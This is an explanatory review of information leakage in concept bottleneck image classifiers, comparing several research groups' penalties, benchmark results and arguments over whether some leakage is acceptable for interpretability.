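| Irrelevant nuisance, MPI3D | 11.3% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Useful nuisances, Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0% |
| Useful nuisance, MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Useful nuisances, CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| Task accuracy, MPI3D | 100% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
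| Task accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

On Shapes3D, the ordinary concept bottleneck carried information about the objects' orientation, even though orientation was not one of the concepts and did not help with the task. So information can leak even when training does not reward it. As in other networks, irrelevant information can persist because nothing in training removes it.

The most revealing result is on MPI3D. The ordinary concept bottleneck identified the concepts perfectly and named the shape correctly 99.9% of the time, but accuracy fell by 75 percentage points when the penalty removed everything except the concepts. A user who saw only the ordinary model's scores would naturally have concluded that the concepts explained the shape. Two other designs that restrict what passes from the concept layer to the predictor reached only 24.2%, so the low score does not seem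 specific to this penalty.

A small leak can be enough for accurate prediction. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, Z removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colours, but the model still classified every shape correctly. This may be because the predictor needs only the shape that the two colours jointly indicate, which can reveal little about either colour on its own. A low score for leakage about nuisances therefore doesn't guarantee that the prediction depends on the concepts.

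The penalty was much less effective on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that nuisances are hard to remove completely from varied pictures and suggest that the encoder's capacity matters. Errors in predicting the concepts probably contribute too, since all the models predicted them with about 85% accuracy. To carry only its concept, a unit must either make no mistakes or make them at random. If a unit for "has fur" wrongly responds to a brown carpet, for example, its value also carries information about the carpet.

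Concept accuracy hardly changed in any of the datasets. On Shapes3D and MPI3D it was 100% for every model, from those that leaked most to those that didn't leak at all. Most people would check concept accuracy first, but it doesn't show whether a model leaks.

The researchers also corrected concepts on the three datasets where the concepts were informative. Correcting several concepts sometimes made the ordinary models less accurate, as with the tiger. Models with a weak or moderate penalty generally benefited most from corrections. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, all the models leaked little and the methods performed almost identically.

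### Charging for all information about the input

Galliamov and colleagues penalise the concept layer in a different way. They write their penalty as I(X;C), but their C stands for the concepts as the model represents them, so in the notation used here it is I(X;Z). It applies to everything the concept layer carries about the input, including the concepts themselves. The two penalties are related by

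I(X;Zⱼ) = I(Zⱼ;Cⱼ) + I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ)

The first term on the right is the information a designer wants, and the second is the surplus that Almudévar and colleagues penalise.

In the four-animal example, suppose training gives a unit one point for each bit it carries about its concept and one for each bit about the species, then subtracts the penalty. The leaky "striped" unit carries 1 bit about the concept and 2 about the species, so it gets 3 points before the penalty, while a clean unit carries 1 bit about each and gets 2.

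| Weight of the penalty | Leaky unit, all information charged | Clean unit, all information charged | Leaky unit, surplus charged | Clean unit, surplus charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Under a weak penalty of either kind, the leaky unit still scores highest, because the extra bit about the species adds more to the score than the penalty subtracts. At a weight of 1.5, the clean unit scores highest under both penalties. At a weight of 3, the penalty on all information puts the clean unit below a unit that carries nothing, which would score zero. The penalty on the surplus doesn't apply to the concept itself, so however high a designer sets its weight, dropping the concept won't improve the score.

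Galliamov and colleagues report gains from adding two versions of their penalty to six kinds of concept bottleneck model. On the bird photographs, the accuracy of a jointly trained model with continuous scores rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%. On aPY, a more varied set of photographs of animals and objects, its accuracy rose from 79.7% to between 85.0% and 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of a model with no concepts. Results on AwA2 were mixed. The same type of model barely changed, and the accuracy of an independently trained model with rounded scores fell from 83.6% to between 82.3% and 83.4%.

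They measured leakage with two impurity scores. One, the Oracle Impurity Score, measures whether the units reveal more about one another's concepts than the true concepts do. With the penalty, the jointly trained model's score on the bird photographs fell from 4.69 to about 2.0. Rounding the concept scores helped much less, as the corresponding hard model still scored 4.31 without the penalty. When groups of concepts were corrected, the penalised models became steadily more accurate, whereas the unpenalised joint model became less accurate partway through.

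The reliability of the impurity score is debatable. Parisini and colleagues report that their own measures outperform the existing ones, but Almudévar and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.90 between the Oracle Impurity Score and the nuisance information in their models across five datasets. So a fall of more than half in the score probably reflects a real reduction in leakage, although the exact amount means little.

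The method seems to help, but it is less certain that it does so by making the concepts minimal. When Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information in each layer during training, some ordinary concept bottleneck models carried less information about the input than their penalised versions. They suggest that the ordinary models compressed too much and lost useful features. That may be right, but a penalty on information about the input should have left the penalised models with less of it. They also tried six weights for the penalty, got inconclusive results and settled on 0.5.

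In one experiment, they removed the half of the bird concepts that contributed most to the predictions and measured leakage again. The jointly trained model's impurity score rose from 4.69 to 16.29 without the penalty, and from about 2.0 to about 13.2 with it. When the concept list lacks information needed for the task, training strongly favors encoding it in the remaining units, and this penalty only partly prevented that.

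### The case for some leakage

Concept lists nearly always lack something. Experts seldom have time to label every relevant property, and they may not know in advance which ones a task will need. In terms of information, a list is complete if the input says nothing more about the target once the concepts are known:

I(Y;X|C) = 0

A list of concepts for recognising reptiles is incomplete without "has scales", so a model that passes on only the listed concepts cannot be as accurate as one that uses the whole image. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that few people will accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for an explanation, so a practical model has to let some extra information through. He asks how to do this without spoiling the concepts.

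He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose the representation of each concept has two parts, Zᵢ = (Aᵢ, Rᵢ), where Aᵢ is the part that a user changes in an intervention and Rᵢ is a remainder that the intervention leaves alone. R stands for all the remainders together. The conditions are

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C) (sufficiency)

I(Y;Aᵢ|Rᵢ,Z₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ) (localisation)

where Z₋ᵢ and C₋ᵢ are the representations and true values of all the other concepts. Sufficiency means that the remainders supply everything about the target that the concepts miss. Localisation means that the part a user can change contributes as much to the prediction as the concept itself should, so the same information isn't also available elsewhere.

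The four animals illustrate both conditions. Suppose "striped" is the only listed concept and the model has a clean unit for it. If the remainder records whether the animal has hooves, both conditions hold, because the unit and the remainder together identify the species and each contributes 1 bit. If the remainder records the species, the first condition still holds but the second fails, because the "striped" unit adds nothing. The predictor could ignore that unit, and a user who corrected it would then see no effect.

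To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It is the error on the target when every concept has its true value, as though a user had corrected them all. If the interventions leave R alone and the predictor is flexible enough, the lowest possible error is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The data fix H(Y|C), so training can reduce this error only by putting more of the missing information into R. That gives sufficiency.

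The formula doesn't guarantee localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If true concept values are always available during part of the training, using them is simpler than encoding the same facts elsewhere. As evidence, he trained a network on bird species with no concept loss but treated some of its units as concepts when applying the new term. Correcting those units made the network more accurate, and the units came to indicate their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%. AUC is the probability that a unit gives a higher value to a random picture with the concept than to a random picture without it, so guessing gives 50%.

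### The test with 22 bird concepts

The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of their 112 concepts. A model restricted to those 22 cannot distinguish two species that differ only in the other 90. The leaky model had 22 labelled units and 500 unlabelled ones, and its predictor used all of them. The comparison model had only the 22 labelled units, and its predictor was trained independently on the true concepts, which leaves little room for leakage.

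| Measurement | Leaky model | Non-leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUC on concepts | 93.7% | 93.9% |

Correcting concepts also worked well in the leaky model. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the non-leaky model was with all 22 concepts correct.

For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga then listed the five units with the largest weights in each of the two predictors. The two lists shared 4.31 units on average. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, so the leaky model was almost as similar to a non-leaky one as the non-leaky models were to each other. Without the extra training term, the same leaky design shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky model.

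That term also affected interventions. Without it, several leaky designs gained nothing from corrected concepts when the concept list had 22 entries, although all of them gained at least a little with the full 112. A predictor with 500 unlabelled units can identify the species from those units and make little use of the concepts. These results show that leakage often makes interventions useless unless the model is trained to prevent it, but not always.

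The result mostly held on four further datasets. One of them, SUN, has 717 classes of scenes with only about 20 pictures each, so the unlabelled units could memorise the training pictures. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore switched off 75% of those units at random during training to push the predictor towards the concepts.

### What users of the leaky model cannot see

The two sides mean different things by "interpretable". For Almudévar and colleagues, a unit is interpretable if its concept fully accounts for its value, which is close to Marconato and colleagues' first condition for alignment. Espinosa Zarlenga uses the field's usual measures: how accurate the concept predictions are, whether correcting them helps, and which concepts have large weights. He complains that critics often call leaky models uninterpretable without saying what would count as evidence, which makes the claim impossible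 to test.

The complaint fairly describes loose talk, but it doesn't apply to a requirement that I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) be zero, because anyone can estimate that quantity and find that a model fails. The requirement's defenders have not shown that people understand a model better when the surplus information is gone. Neither paper includes a test of whether people can predict what a model will do, which would help settle the question.

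The usual measurements are also weak evidence here. The models on Shapes3D and MPI3D all had perfect concept scores but leaked very different amounts, so equal scores don't show that two models are equally interpretable. Comparing the five largest weights ignores the combined effect of the rest. If all the units were equally active, 500 unlabelled units with weights a hundredth the size of the top five could together add as much to a species' total as those five concepts. The gap in accuracy means that, for at least a quarter of the test photographs, the leaky model named the right species and the non-leaky one didn't, so the unlabelled units do have a large effect.

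For those birds, a user of the leaky model can read, check and correct the 22 concept scores, but they don't show her why the model chose one species over another with the same 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that she can't fully reconstruct the model's reasoning, but argues that leakage is not the cause, because an incomplete list of concepts prevents this in a non-leaky model too.

This reply conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why a model gave its answer. An incomplete list of concepts cannot explain the bird's species, but it can explain a non-leaky model's answer, because that answer depends only on the concept scores. A user could work out the prediction from the 22 scores and the weights with a calculator, even when the prediction is wrong. She still wouldn't know how the encoder produced the scores, but she would know that nothing else reached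 the predictor, which she can't know with the leaky model.

How much this matters depends on what she wants the explanation for. If she is a birdwatcher who wants the right species and a model that responds when she corrects it, the leaky model is clearly better. If she is a doctor who wants to rule out that the model is relying on the metal token on the X-ray, the leaky model's explanation may be worse than none, because information about the token could pass through the unlabelled units while the listed concepts all look medically sensible. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but sets them aside because they affect all neural networks. They do, but detecting shortcuts is one of the main reasons to build a model with readable concepts.

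The two positions may be closer in practice than they sound. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a separate unlabelled unit for useful information that the concepts lack, while keeping the penalty on the labelled ones. That would be a stricter form of Espinosa Zarlenga's benign leakage. A user could then replace the unlabelled part with values from another picture and see whether the prediction changed. If the prediction stayed the same across a range of pictures, the concepts would probably be enough to explain it. Otherwise, the user would at least know that the explanation was incomplete.

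A longer list of concepts would make the choice less stark. Schoen and colleagues report that, on commonly used datasets, image classifiers can match the best existing results using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision. This suggests that the need for leakage depends on the list and the task. A complete list is easier to write for standard datasets than for most of medicine, where nobody may know what it would contain.

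### Concepts labelled by other models

Large models that process both images and text can now supply the labels, which makes a long list of concepts practical. A language model proposes concepts that might distinguish the classes, such as "has a necktie". A second model, often CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, rates how well each picture fits each concept. The concept bottleneck model then learns from these ratings instead of human labels. Another approach uses a model that draws boxes around objects in pictures, which makes it possible to check during training where each concept appears.

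Debole and colleagues tested three such designs on three datasets where experts had labelled the concepts. They gave every design the experts' list of concepts, so any difference came from the labels, not the choice of concepts. The automatic labels could differ noticeably from the experts', depending on the task. Models often made correct predictions from poor concepts, and accurate concepts were not necessarily good by other standards, such as freedom from leakage.

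Accuracy on the target is a poor guide to whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. A model might detect neckties where there are none and still use its "necktie" unit successfully to separate men from women. A reader of the explanation would think the model relied on clothing, when the unit had learned some other cue.

Cheaper labels do not remove the need for leakage either. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that models with automatically generated concepts still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks, which implies that their concept lists miss useful information. Automatic labelling also works only for concepts that people can put into words and the labelling model can recognise. This rules out many specialised fields, often those where experts' time is most expensive.

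A penalty on leakage can't repair bad labels. If CLIP treats every white collar as a necktie, a unit that carries only its labelled concept will repeat that mistake. The unit would have no surplus by Almudévar and colleagues' measure, but a person who read the label "necktie" would still misunderstand what the unit represents.
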